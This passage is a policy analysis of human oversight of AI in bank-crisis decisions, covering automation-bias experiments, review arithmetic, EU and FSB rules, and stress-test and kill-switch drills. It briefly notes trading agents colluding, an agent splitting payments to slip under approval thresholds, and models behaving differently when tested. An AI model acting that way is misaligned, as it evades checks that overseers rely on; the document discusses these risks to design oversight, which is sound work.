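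One practical solution is to use two valuations. The AI system reads every loan file and makes its best estimate, while staff run a simpler model whose few assumptions they can state and defend. The authority bases its decision on the simpler model and uses the AI estimate to look for mistakes in it.

For the invented bank, the simple model gives a loss of 10% and the AI system 15%, a difference of £3 billion. Staff ask the system which loans account for most of the gap and spend Saturday checking them. They find that loans to property developers have much weaker collateral than the bank reported, which explains £2 billion of the difference. By Sunday they still can't explain the remaining £1 billion, so the official adopts a loss of about 13%, which excludes it, and records the disagreement. Large depositors lose £2 billion instead of £3 billion. If they sue, the court can examine the developers'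 loans and decide whether the official was right.

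## Keeping human judgement effective when AI advises

An official's final say is likely to change decisions only if she has the time and means to question the AI's advice. She can question an AI estimate of a bank's losses if she has most of a weekend and a second valuation model, but she will probably sign it if she has only an hour and a single recommendation on her screen.

### How advice becomes a decision

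Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that authorities can confine AI to advice, partly because the system chooses which options to show. Suppose it compares 40 ways of rescuing a bank and presents the three that cost the public least, all of which impose losses on large depositors. The seventh-cheapest would spare them and cost £200 million more, but the official never sees it. She can choose any of the three, but whoever wrote the ranking rule has already decided that large depositors will lose money. The authority could have the system also show the cheapest option that spares each major group, which would add only a few lines to the screen.

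Officials may also be unable to follow the reasoning behind a recommendation. In International Banker's *AI Is Transforming Finance. Can We Keep the Financial System Safe?* (2026), Tobias Adrian of the IMF warns that managers, boards, supervisors and even developers can find it hard to understand why some models made a particular lending decision. Central Banking's *Central banks’ AI policies must ‘catch up’ with times* quotes him as saying that even sophisticated institutions can struggle to explain how an AI-based strategy behaved under stress. An official who can't follow the reasoning can judge the system only by its track record, most of which comes from calm years.

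A loan proposal is much easier to check than advice on a rescue. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally, describes a bank's loan assistant in the June draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The assistant prepares a preliminary credit proposal in 15 minutes instead of more than a day, and extracts financial data with over 80% accuracy. If each of ten figures in a proposal had an independent 80% chance of being right, only 11% of proposals would contain no error. The person who approves the loan can compare every figure with the borrower's accounts, but there is no such record to show whether a rescue will stop a run.

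Rejecting the advice can also look reckless. An official who follows a wrong recommendation shares the blame with everyone who chose the system, but if she overrules a right one, she has to explain alone why she thought she knew better. Suppose the second mistake would hurt her career three times as much as the first, and let *p* be the chance that the recommendation is wrong. The expected harm to her career is *p* if she follows it and 3(1 − *p*) if she rejects it. Rejecting it is therefore better for her only if *p* is above 75%, so she would still follow it if she were 70% sure that it was wrong.

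### What happens when people review AI output

Experiments on automation bias began with machines simpler than today's AI. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a flight simulation, some of them with a computer aid that was usually reliable. Students with the aid noticed only 59% of the events it failed to announce, although their instruments showed them correctly, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events. A supervisor could similarly miss signs of trouble at a bank that the early-warning tool has not flagged.

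People also accept advice that is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 scans, 12 suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

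Training in AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a course on using AI, into two groups. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. One group received correct advice from a language model, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 85% and the second 73%.

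The closest of these experiments to financial work used management consultants. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave them interview notes and a spreadsheet and asked which of a company's brands had the most potential. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4, then a leading model, would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of consultants without AI answered correctly, compared with 60–70% of those who used it. Current models would probably solve that task, but a new kind of crisis might mislead them in the same way.

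Better AI can make the people reviewing its advice less accurate. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess job applications with help from AI of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and were less accurate than those with the weaker AI. Time pressure can also make people less likely to correct an AI's mistakes. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that people moved away from a wrong AI prediction more often when they had 25 seconds than when they had 10.

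*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

None of these experiments tested central bankers during a run. Several also included far more errors than a good system would make in routine work, and participants had very little to lose by misjudging an invented case. An official with a bank's survival at stake may concentrate harder, but she may also be exhausted and afraid of being the only one to disagree.

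### When review improves accuracy

A short calculation explains why human review can help in one setting and do harm in another. Let *q* be the share of AI recommendations that are right. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of the wrong ones and wrongly overrides a share *w* of the right ones. Accuracy after the review is

*q*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *q*)*d*

This is higher than *q* only if the reviewer repairs more recommendations than she spoils:

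(1 − *q*)*d* > *qw*

The table uses illustrative numbers, not measurements.

| Situation | AI accuracy (*q*) | Errors corrected (*d*) | Right answers overridden (*w*) | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.87 |
| Crisis, with time to think | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.66 |
| Crisis, in haste | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.58 |

Suppose a human reviewer overturns 10% of an AI's correct recommendations and corrects 30% of its wrong ones. If 95 of 100 routine recommendations are right, she overturns an average of 9.5 correct ones and corrects 1.5 wrong ones, so accuracy falls by eight percentage points. If only 60 of 100 are right in a crisis, she overturns 6 and corrects 12, so accuracy rises by six points. But if haste reduces the share of errors she corrects from 30% to 10%, she corrects only 4, and accuracy falls by two points.

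Haste might also make her override fewer right answers, because she has no time to form objections. If *w* falls to 0.05, she spoils 3 right answers and corrects 4 wrong ones, a gain of one point, which is too little to justify delaying every decision in a run.

It follows from this condition that review does harm when the AI's accuracy is above *d*/(*d* + *w*), which is 75% when *d* = 0.3 and *w* = 0.1. In the mammography experiment, the limit is 72% for the most experienced radiologists and 49% for the least experienced. The suggestions in the main set were right 70% of the time. By this calculation, the experienced group's review raised accuracy slightly, to 71%, while the inexperienced group would have done better to accept every suggestion.

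Because of the wrong-way risk of AI, *q* may drop just when a crisis begins, which makes review more valuable. But a reviewer who has spent years approving good recommendations may have stopped looking for bad ones, and a crisis gives her less time to look. The authority therefore can't assume that the *d* it measured in a quiet month will hold in a crisis.

The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If each AI error does harm *L* and each wrong override does harm *C*, review is worthwhile when (1 − *q*)*dL* is greater than *qwC*. In the routine case, this requires *L* to be more than 6.3 times *C*. Wrongly sending £1 billion to an insolvent bank could easily do more than 6.3 times as much harm as delaying a sound loan by an hour, so a person should check such payments even when the system is right 95% of the time. For an order to send an extra report, the two harms are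 probably similar, so checking every order would do more harm than good.

An authority can improve the result further by reviewing only the doubtful cases. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations. It is right in 98% of the 900 cases it marks as confident and 60% of the 100 it marks as uncertain, or 942 in total. If a reviewer checks all 1,000, correcting 30% of the wrong recommendations (*d* = 0.3) but overturning 10% of the right ones (*w* = 0.1), the total falls to about 865. If she checks only the uncertain ones, it rises to 948, and she has ten times as long for each. This works only if the system's confidence ratings are reliable, which is hard to confirm for a crisis unlike any in its data. She should therefore also review any case that involves a large payment or a sudden change in the incoming data, whatever the system's confidence.

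### What the rules ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

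These duties hardly apply to crisis management. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, but not of companies, and pricing individuals' life and health insurance. It doesn't include securities trading, a bank's liquidity management, or an authority's decisions on emergency lending and resolution. The list covers safety components of some critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply and road traffic, but not payment systems or clearing houses. The European Commission can add uses that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, but not uses that threaten only financial stability.

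Where the high-risk duties do apply, they have not yet started. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The FSB's guidance covers more of finance but is not binding. It addresses financial institutions, so an authority would have to choose to apply it to its own AI. Under the June draft, oversight is meaningful only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The draft recommends rewarding staff for the quality of their reviews, recording when they override the AI, and investigating anyone who approves every recommendation.

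That last check needs care because a perfect reviewer of a system that is right 99% of the time would approve 99% of its recommendations, almost the same share as someone who approves them all without reading. The authority could tell the two apart by planting known errors. If a reviewer catches 15 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate of *d* is 0.3, though with so few cases the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.2 and 0.44.

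The FSB published its final text on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the intensity of oversight should also depend on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is.

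The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now advises firms to recognise that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This change is sensible because a manager who thinks of an agent as a junior colleague may expect it to hesitate before doing something absurd. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) also quotes a warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A bank that gives its treasury agent access to another payment system should therefore review the approval triggers.

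The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for banks in the EU, has taken a similar position in interviews. In Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs*, the EBA's head of digital finance, Ruta Merkeviciute, says people should check AI at numerous points in a process, not only at the end. She wants more human control over more complex models, so that banks can explain the results to supervisors. Her colleague Alain Otaegui says that even for highly automated work such as identity checks, banks need "at least some minimum level of human on the loop".

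The value of intermediate checks depends on how easy each step is to verify. If an AI process has five steps and each is right 95% of the time, all five are right only 77% of the time. A reviewer who can compare each step with a reliable record might correct 90% of the errors and override only 1% of the right results. Each step would then be right 98.6% of the time, and the whole process 93%. With the weaker reviewer from the table, who corrects 30% and overrides 10%, the same checks would reduce each step's accuracy from 95% to 87%.

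### The dispute over the human in the loop

Regulators disagreed in 2026 about how much to rely on human approval. Breeden, who considers it unrealistic for people to approve every action an agent takes, said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that finance may need more sophisticated governance and accountability. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026), published by Risk.net, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. The practical reason given in the FSB's draft is that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make a mistake in any of them, and people can't monitor all these steps in real time as the number of agents grows.

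Others put more weight on human judgement. Adrian (2026), in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, argues that AI should augment supervisors' judgement, not replace it, because over-reliance on automated output can create blind spots during stress. Business Today summarised the IMF's message more strongly, saying that human oversight is essential, particularly in crises, when models trained on historical data may behave unpredictably. Central banks' experience lends this some support. *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025), a report from the central banking think tank OMFIF, finds that the institutions with the most advanced AI are also the most worried about it, partly because AI tools often misinterpret unusual scenarios.

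The two sides are mostly talking about different actions. Breeden was discussing firms' agents, which may act thousands of times a day, while Adrian's principle concerns the supervisors' own tools. Suppose a bank's treasury agent makes 5,000 payments a day. Approving them all at one minute each would take 83 hours, which is a full day's work for more than ten people. If only payments above £50 million need approval and there are 25 of these, one person can spend ten minutes on each and finish in about four hours.

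This solution can fail during a run. If the number of large payments rises to 300, reviewing them will take 50 hours, and whoever is on duty will start approving them unread. The agent might also split a payment of £200 million into five of £40 million, without any intention to deceive, because smaller payments go through faster. A limit on the total it can send to one recipient in a day would deal with the splitting. The bank also has to decide in advance which payments will wait when there are too many to review.

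People can sometimes approve rules instead of individual actions. The FSB's draft describes a large bank whose agent looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules to detect them. The bank processes millions of payments a day, but its fraud team approves only the new rules. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20% in a year, though the bank's own figures don't show how much of that fall came from the agent. For a crisis, the equivalent would be a committee that approves lending terms in advance. This is a form of pre-commitment and has the weaknesses described earlier.

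Holding an executive accountable for an AI agent's mistakes is a weaker substitute for human approval of its actions than supporters suggest. Accountability gives her good reason to test the agent and set tight limits, but punishing her afterwards won't bring back the deposits if the agent has helped to start a run. Accountability is enough when the bank can reverse an action or absorb the loss. Large, irreversible actions should also require someone's approval beforehand, as long as there is time for a meaningful review.

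### A procedure for the hour before a decision

An authority can improve its officials' chances of judging well by setting the order in which they work. Suppose a bank asks the central bank for an emergency loan of £10 billion at 2 p.m. The bank will run out of cash at 4 p.m. and the payment takes half an hour, so officials must decide by 3:30. The central bank's AI system has already produced a recommendation.

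The officials should not see the AI's advice until two of them have spent 30 minutes separately writing down whether the bank is solvent, by roughly how much, and why. One might write "solvent by £1 billion to £3 billion, because the loans looked sound in last month's inspection". *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs of this kind on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Making participants decide before they saw the AI's advice, wait for it or ask for it reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so officials may skip this step unless the authority makes it compulsory.

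Officials who commit to an answer before seeing the system's advice may defend it against better advice, which raises *w*. Writing down a range and a reason helps. If the system's estimate falls inside the range, the officials have little to argue about. If it puts the bank £2 billion below solvency, they know from their written reason to compare the system's assessment of the loans with last month's inspection.

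At 2:30 the officials see the recommendation and a second model's result. Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence if they share data or a vendor, as it is when a bank and a supervisor use the same model. If each model is right 80% of the time on whether a bank is solvent and their errors are independent, they are right in 94% of the cases where they agree. If half of each model's errors coincide with the other's, that share falls to 87.5%. Disagreement is useful in both cases because the officials can spend the next half hour on the points where the models differ.

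Anyone who still disagrees at 3 p.m. records the disagreement in a sentence or two, with the evidence that would change their mind. The record should protect the dissenter and inform later reviews. In the earlier example, the official rejected advice only when she was more than 75% sure it was wrong. If her superiors treated wrongly rejecting advice and wrongly following it alike, that threshold would fall to 50%. But a dissent should not automatically block the loan, because one stubborn person could then override many right answers.

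The time limit has to leave enough time for someone else to take over. If the official in charge hasn't decided by 3:15, the decision passes to a named deputy, who has been in the room since 2:00 and doesn't need a briefing. When officials have only five minutes, they will probably correct very few errors. It is then safer to use a rule they wrote in advance, with a kill switch in case it misfires, than to have them approve decisions they don't have time to review.

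The authority also has to decide what happens if nobody answers by 3:30. For the loan, the default could be a first instalment of £2 billion against good collateral. This would limit the central bank's loss and, at the original pace of withdrawals, keep the bank open a little longer. The authority should never treat silence as consent to close a bank, because nobody can undo the closure the next morning.

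Firms also need defaults for when nobody answers an AI agent's request, and a default that suits one bank can harm the system. A treasury agent that asks permission to withdraw money from a troubled bank may be set to go ahead if the request expires. If many banks choose that setting, bad news at 3 a.m. could start a run while the staff who might have refused are asleep. If the agents wait instead, the money stays until morning, but each bank risks being the last to withdraw and so has a reason to change the setting. Supervisors should therefore ask what each bank's agent does when a request goes unanswered, and set a common rule if too many agents would withdraw.

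## Rehearsing a crisis and the switch-off of AI systems

An authority can name deputies, set time limits and install a kill switch, and still not know whether these measures would work together in a crisis. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* reports that Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote in September 2026 that "understanding, testing and establishing credible points of intervention must come first", and argued that regulation of AI is the wrong place to start. A kill switch is not a credible point of intervention until someone has tried it under pressure.

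### What an ordinary stress test leaves out

In an ordinary stress test, the authority gives each bank a scenario, such as a deep recession, and checks whether the bank's capital would last. The test leaves out how firms react to one another. Suppose five funds each plan to borrow an extra £2 billion from the same bank in a crisis, while the bank plans to lend nothing extra. All six firms pass their own tests, but together the funds are counting on £10 billion that the bank doesn't plan to lend.

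The Bank of England (2024) designed its system-wide exploratory scenario to find such conflicts. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and clearing houses. In the scenario, a geopolitical crisis hit markets for ten trading days. Gilt yields rose by 1.15 percentage points, slightly less than in 2022, and the extra yield on sterling corporate bonds rose by 1.3 points, about as much as in March 2020. A medium-sized hedge fund also defaulted.

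In the first round, investment firms and funds calculated their daily losses and explained what they would do, and banks said how much they would lend and trade. The Bank added up the answers and looked for plans that clashed. It then made the scenario worse to reflect their answers, with a larger shock to corporate bonds and tighter lending, and asked the firms to reconsider.

Firms other than banks faced about £94 billion of margin calls, which are demands for collateral on loans and derivatives. They met most of their need by pledging assets, but many had also expected to borrow more through repo than banks were willing to lend. Several types of firm planned to sell corporate bonds at the same time, faster than anyone would buy them. The gilt market coped, partly because LDI funds now hold larger buffers, but banks would soon have stopped buying if sales had continued. In *The SWES*, a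 speech on the results, Foulger (2024) stressed that each firm's plan could be sensible by itself.

The answers were statements of intent, and firms may act differently when their own money is at risk. The answers also went out of date quickly. The exercise used firms' positions on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were net lenders of cash in the gilt repo market, but during 2024 the funds became large net borrowers.

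### Adding AI agents

In 2024, the firms' staff could describe their own plans. But if a bank's treasury uses an AI agent that can move money without approval, the treasurer can only guess what the agent will do, so it would be better to include the agent in the exercise.

The bank would make an isolated copy of the agent, with the same model version, instructions and permissions. The organisers would send it simulated prices and news, add up the orders from all the agents, calculate new prices and send those back. They could run hundreds of rounds in an afternoon instead of two rounds over several months. The bank's staff should take part, with the same screens and the same power to stop the agent as on a normal day, because the exercise also has to test whether they would use that power.

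One run is not enough, because an agent may respond differently to the same situation each time. Suppose ten banks' agents each withdraw their money in 8% of runs, independently. A single run then has a 43% chance of showing no withdrawals. A hundred runs would show roughly how often the agents withdraw and whether they tend to do so together. The organisers could then vary the models and the data separately to find the cause, as Project Logos might do in its simulated market.

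They should also watch for risks other than selling. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, is concerned that trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of liquidity. An exercise could measure how many agents stop offering to buy when prices become volatile.

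An agent might also detect that it is in an exercise. Breeden points to evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real situations. The organisers can check for this by replaying a recent turbulent day and comparing the agent's orders with those it sent at the time. If the two sets differ widely, the authority should not rely on the agent's answers about a crisis.

### What Parliament asked for and what it got

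On 20 January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. The committee wanted the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests so that firms could prepare for market shocks triggered by automated systems, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026).

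Parliament published the replies from the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA on 16 April (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). In the Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the "wait and see" description but agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable. She wrote that the Bank was analysing how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and markets, adding AI to cyber and operational tests, and studying herding among trading agents, but she did not promise a separate AI stress test. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* fairly describes the outcome as an agreement to take steps, though the Bank had already begun much of this work.

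The table lists the exercises since then, as reported in Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) and Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

| Exercise | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Industry simulation | October 2026 | Disruption at a global cloud provider |
| Authorities' exercise | Planned for December 2026 | Coordination during several cyber incidents involving frontier AI |
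| Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test | 2027 | Disruption linked to frontier AI, and recovery from it |
| Second system-wide scenario, on private markets | Due to end in 2027 | A global recession, including a fall in the value of AI companies |
| Next system-wide scenario | Undecided | Turmoil caused by AI is one option |

These tests are useful, but neither outlet describes one in which firms' own agents trade or withdraw money. That scenario is closest to the shock the Committee had in mind. The Financial Policy Committee examined the same danger in November, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

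The Bank has a reasonable defence for waiting to test firms' AI agents. Breeden wrote in April that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, so a test might find little. But she also expected the risks to increase, potentially rapidly, and the first system-wide scenario took 17 months from launch to final report. If the Bank waits until agents control a large share of liquidity, it could get the results more than a year too late.

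### Digital twins and their limits

A digital twin is a computer copy of a real system that its operators keep up to date. Breeden suggests that AI agents could combine many kinds of information to work out how current conditions might go wrong, perhaps using a digital twin of the financial system to simulate how firms interact.

Such a twin would need a record of what each firm owns and owes, the contracts between firms, and a rule or an AI agent to represent each firm's decisions. An official could then use it to estimate what would happen if a particular hedge fund failed tomorrow. Unlike the 2024 exercise, the twin could produce a result the same day, using that week's positions.

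The authority can update positions with new reports, but it learns little in calm weeks about how firms react in a crisis. Those reactions also change when policy does, which is the Lucas critique again. Suppose a group of funds holds £10 billion in cash and would need £12 billion in a crisis. A twin trained on their past behaviour predicts £2 billion of forced sales, or none if the central bank offers a £3 billion lending facility. The central bank announces the facility, and the funds cut their cash to £8 billion because they now expect help. In the crisis they are £4 billion short, and even with the facility they have to sell £1 billion of assets.

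The twin's data and arithmetic were correct, but it assumed that the funds would keep holding £10 billion. Officials could reduce this danger by asking for results under several assumptions about behaviour, including behaviour that has never occurred. They could also have the twin predict firms' answers before each system-wide exercise, and learn from its worst errors which reactions it predicts badly. I would not let such a twin start a rescue by itself, but it could be very good at finding scenarios for people to rehearse.

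### The double coincidence

Danielsson uses the term "double coincidence" for a shock that firms could manage on a calm day but that becomes systemic because it hits during a liquidity crisis. The shock might be a cyberattack or an outage at an AI supplier. It leaves banks unsure which payments will arrive, so they hoard cash and deepen the shortage. If it disables the payment system, the central bank may also be unable to send emergency loans to the banks that need them.

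An AI outage during a financial crisis is more likely than it sounds. If a major AI supplier has a serious outage on five random days a year, a crisis with 16 acute days has about a 20% chance of including at least one of them. An attacker can make the overlap more likely by waiting to strike until the financial system is under stress, which is visible in funding costs and market volatility. Danielsson adds that a hostile state could create the stress first, for example by spreading a false report about a bank or disabling a smaller institution.

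Past incidents can therefore make a central bank overconfident. If it has handled 20 outages without trouble, but all of them on calm days, it has learned little about handling one in a crisis.

Shared suppliers increase the danger. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank cited recent Microsoft and Google cloud outages as a reason for firms not to rely on one provider of critical software. In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, Bailey urged firms to prepare for attacks on shared suppliers, and even to rebuild critical systems from scratch, according to The Insider's *Глава Банка Англии призвал финансовые организации готовиться к ИИ-атакам*.

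### A drill, hour by hour

In this invented drill, a central bank uses an AI system to track banks' cash and check collateral for routine loans. Several banks and brokers use the same supplier. At 8 a.m. on the third day of a funding squeeze, six banks each have £4 billion in cash and are each losing £0.5 billion an hour, so they will run out at 4 p.m.

| Time | What the organisers simulate | What staff have to do |
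|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The system freezes and keeps showing the 9:00 balances as current | Notice by 9:30, by comparing the balances with payment records |
| 9:45 | The supplier reports a cyberattack | A named official decides whether to switch the system off |
| 10:00 | The system is off, and some banks' payments are late | Six analysts take over, one for each bank, and tell banks that the delays are technical |
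| 10:15 | Brokers' AI agents trade on old data | The exchange suspends trading in bank shares |
| 11:15 | A fake video claims that one bank is insolvent | Analysts deliver a table of all six banks' cash, and press staff respond |
| 1:00 | Two banks' loan records are incomplete | Analysts judge whether each bank is solvent |
| 2:00 | The triggered facility has not started, because its trigger used data from the failed system | A committee opens it by hand |
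| 2:30 | The usual payment channel is down | Staff send the loans through the backup channel |
| 3:00 | Brokers report that they have disconnected the faulty agents | The exchange checks this and lifts the halt |
| 5:00 | The supplier says the system is safe | Officials keep it off and test it overnight against the analysts' figures |

The loans arrive 90 minutes before the banks run out of cash, but only because the central bank has six analysts who can each assess a bank in three hours. With three analysts, half the banks would wait until 4 p.m. for an assessment, and any loan to them would come too late.

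The exchange shouldn't lift the halt just because the supplier says the fault is over. Brokers have to confirm which agents are still connected, and the exchange has to know whether enough buyers are ready to return. The central bank's announcement of its loans could encourage buyers to return, so the two institutions have good reason to rehearse together.

Staff should know that a drill is coming but not when it will start or what will fail. The organisers should make some key people unavailable without warning. All payments must stay inside a test system. Every message needs a label clearly marking it as part of the drill, because a leaked message about six failing banks could start a real run.

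### What to measure, and what counts as failure

The central bank should set its limits before the drill, or people will be tempted to call any result a success. These are the invented results.

| Measure | Limit | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the fault to someone noticing | 30 minutes | 45 minutes, when the supplier called | Fail |
| From the alert to a decision | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | Pass |
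| Reaching the named official or a deputy | 10 minutes | Deputy answered after 7 minutes | Pass |
| Cash table without the AI | By 11:15, with no error above £0.25 billion | On time, but one bank's cash was wrong by £1 billion | Fail |
| New harm from the switch-off | No sound bank loses funding | A routine £200 million loan was held up for two hours | Fail |

Officials worked with wrong figures for 55 minutes, during which the six banks lost £2.75 billion that did not appear on the screen. The central bank would have missed this problem if it had measured only the time from alert to decision, which was a satisfactory ten minutes. Automatically comparing the figures with payment records would address this failure better than holding faster meetings.

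To assess the harm from switching off, the organisers can also rerun the scenario with the faulty system left on until 11 a.m. By then, the system would have shown every bank with two more hours of cash than it really had. Switching off was therefore the right decision, even though it delayed a loan. The remedy for the delay is to give the collateral checks their own switch.

Random calls at night are an easy way to test more often whether people can be reached. If the drill needs one person each from the central bank, the Treasury and the exchange, and each answers 90% of the time, all three answer only 73% of the time. With a deputy for each, the figure rises to 97%, provided the deputies don't tend to be unavailable when their bosses are, as they would be in a shared meeting. Even 20 successful calls out of 20 would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

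A failed drill should lead to repairs and a repeat of the part that went wrong. If managers punish staff for the result, the organisers will probably write easier drills.

### Systems that nobody can turn off

An AI system with a working off switch can still be impossible to turn off in practice if nobody can do the urgent part of its work in the time available. Suppose the system reads the daily reports of 200 banks, and a person needs an hour and a half for each. Ten people would take 30 hours, which is too slow during a bank run, but they could read the reports of the 20 largest banks in three hours. A fallback plan should therefore list which work staff will do first and which they will leave undone.

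Some tasks have no human fallback. Nobody will check three million loans by hand, for example, but that work can usually wait a week. The dangerous tasks are urgent ones that staff no longer know how to do. An authority can look for these tasks by switching off one AI system at a time on quiet days and recording how long staff keep up.

An authority could also keep a second AI system in reserve. Breeden asks whether important firms should need completely separate backup systems, or the ability to rebuild core systems quickly from bare hardware. She also raises the possibility that one institution could take over another's basic functions during a disruption, citing Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme. A second system would keep the work going during an outage at the first supplier. It would help less if both systems ran on the same cloud or if officials had stopped trusting AI output, and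 staff would still get no practice in working without AI.

Practice itself is fairly cheap. If 30 people work without AI for one day a month and 60 people join a full drill twice a year, practice takes 480 working days a year. If each employee costs £100,000 a year and works 220 days, that comes to about £220,000 a year, or £9.4 million over the 43 years between crises. If the only benefit were a better chance of avoiding one mistaken loan that would cost £150 million, practice would have to raise that chance by about six percentage points to cover its cost.

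Keeping enough people to practise costs far more. If AI does the routine work of ten experienced analysts and the authority employs them anyway, it pays another £1 million a year. The required improvement then rises to about 35 percentage points, which is hard to justify on the basis of one loan. The case for keeping them depends on the cost of the crisis itself. Danielsson puts the lost output in the trillions, and reducing the cost of a £1 trillion crisis by 0.01% would save £100 million.

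Between crises, the analysts can do the random checks of the AI's routine work, which keeps their skills current. They should also meet the banks they would have to assess, since the drill allowed only three hours for each bank.

Private firms have less reason to pay for this because an orderly switch-off mostly benefits other firms, while keeping spare staff puts a firm at a cost disadvantage. Supervisors could remove that disadvantage by requiring every large bank to run its treasury without AI for one day a year, on a date the supervisor chooses, and to report how many payments were late.
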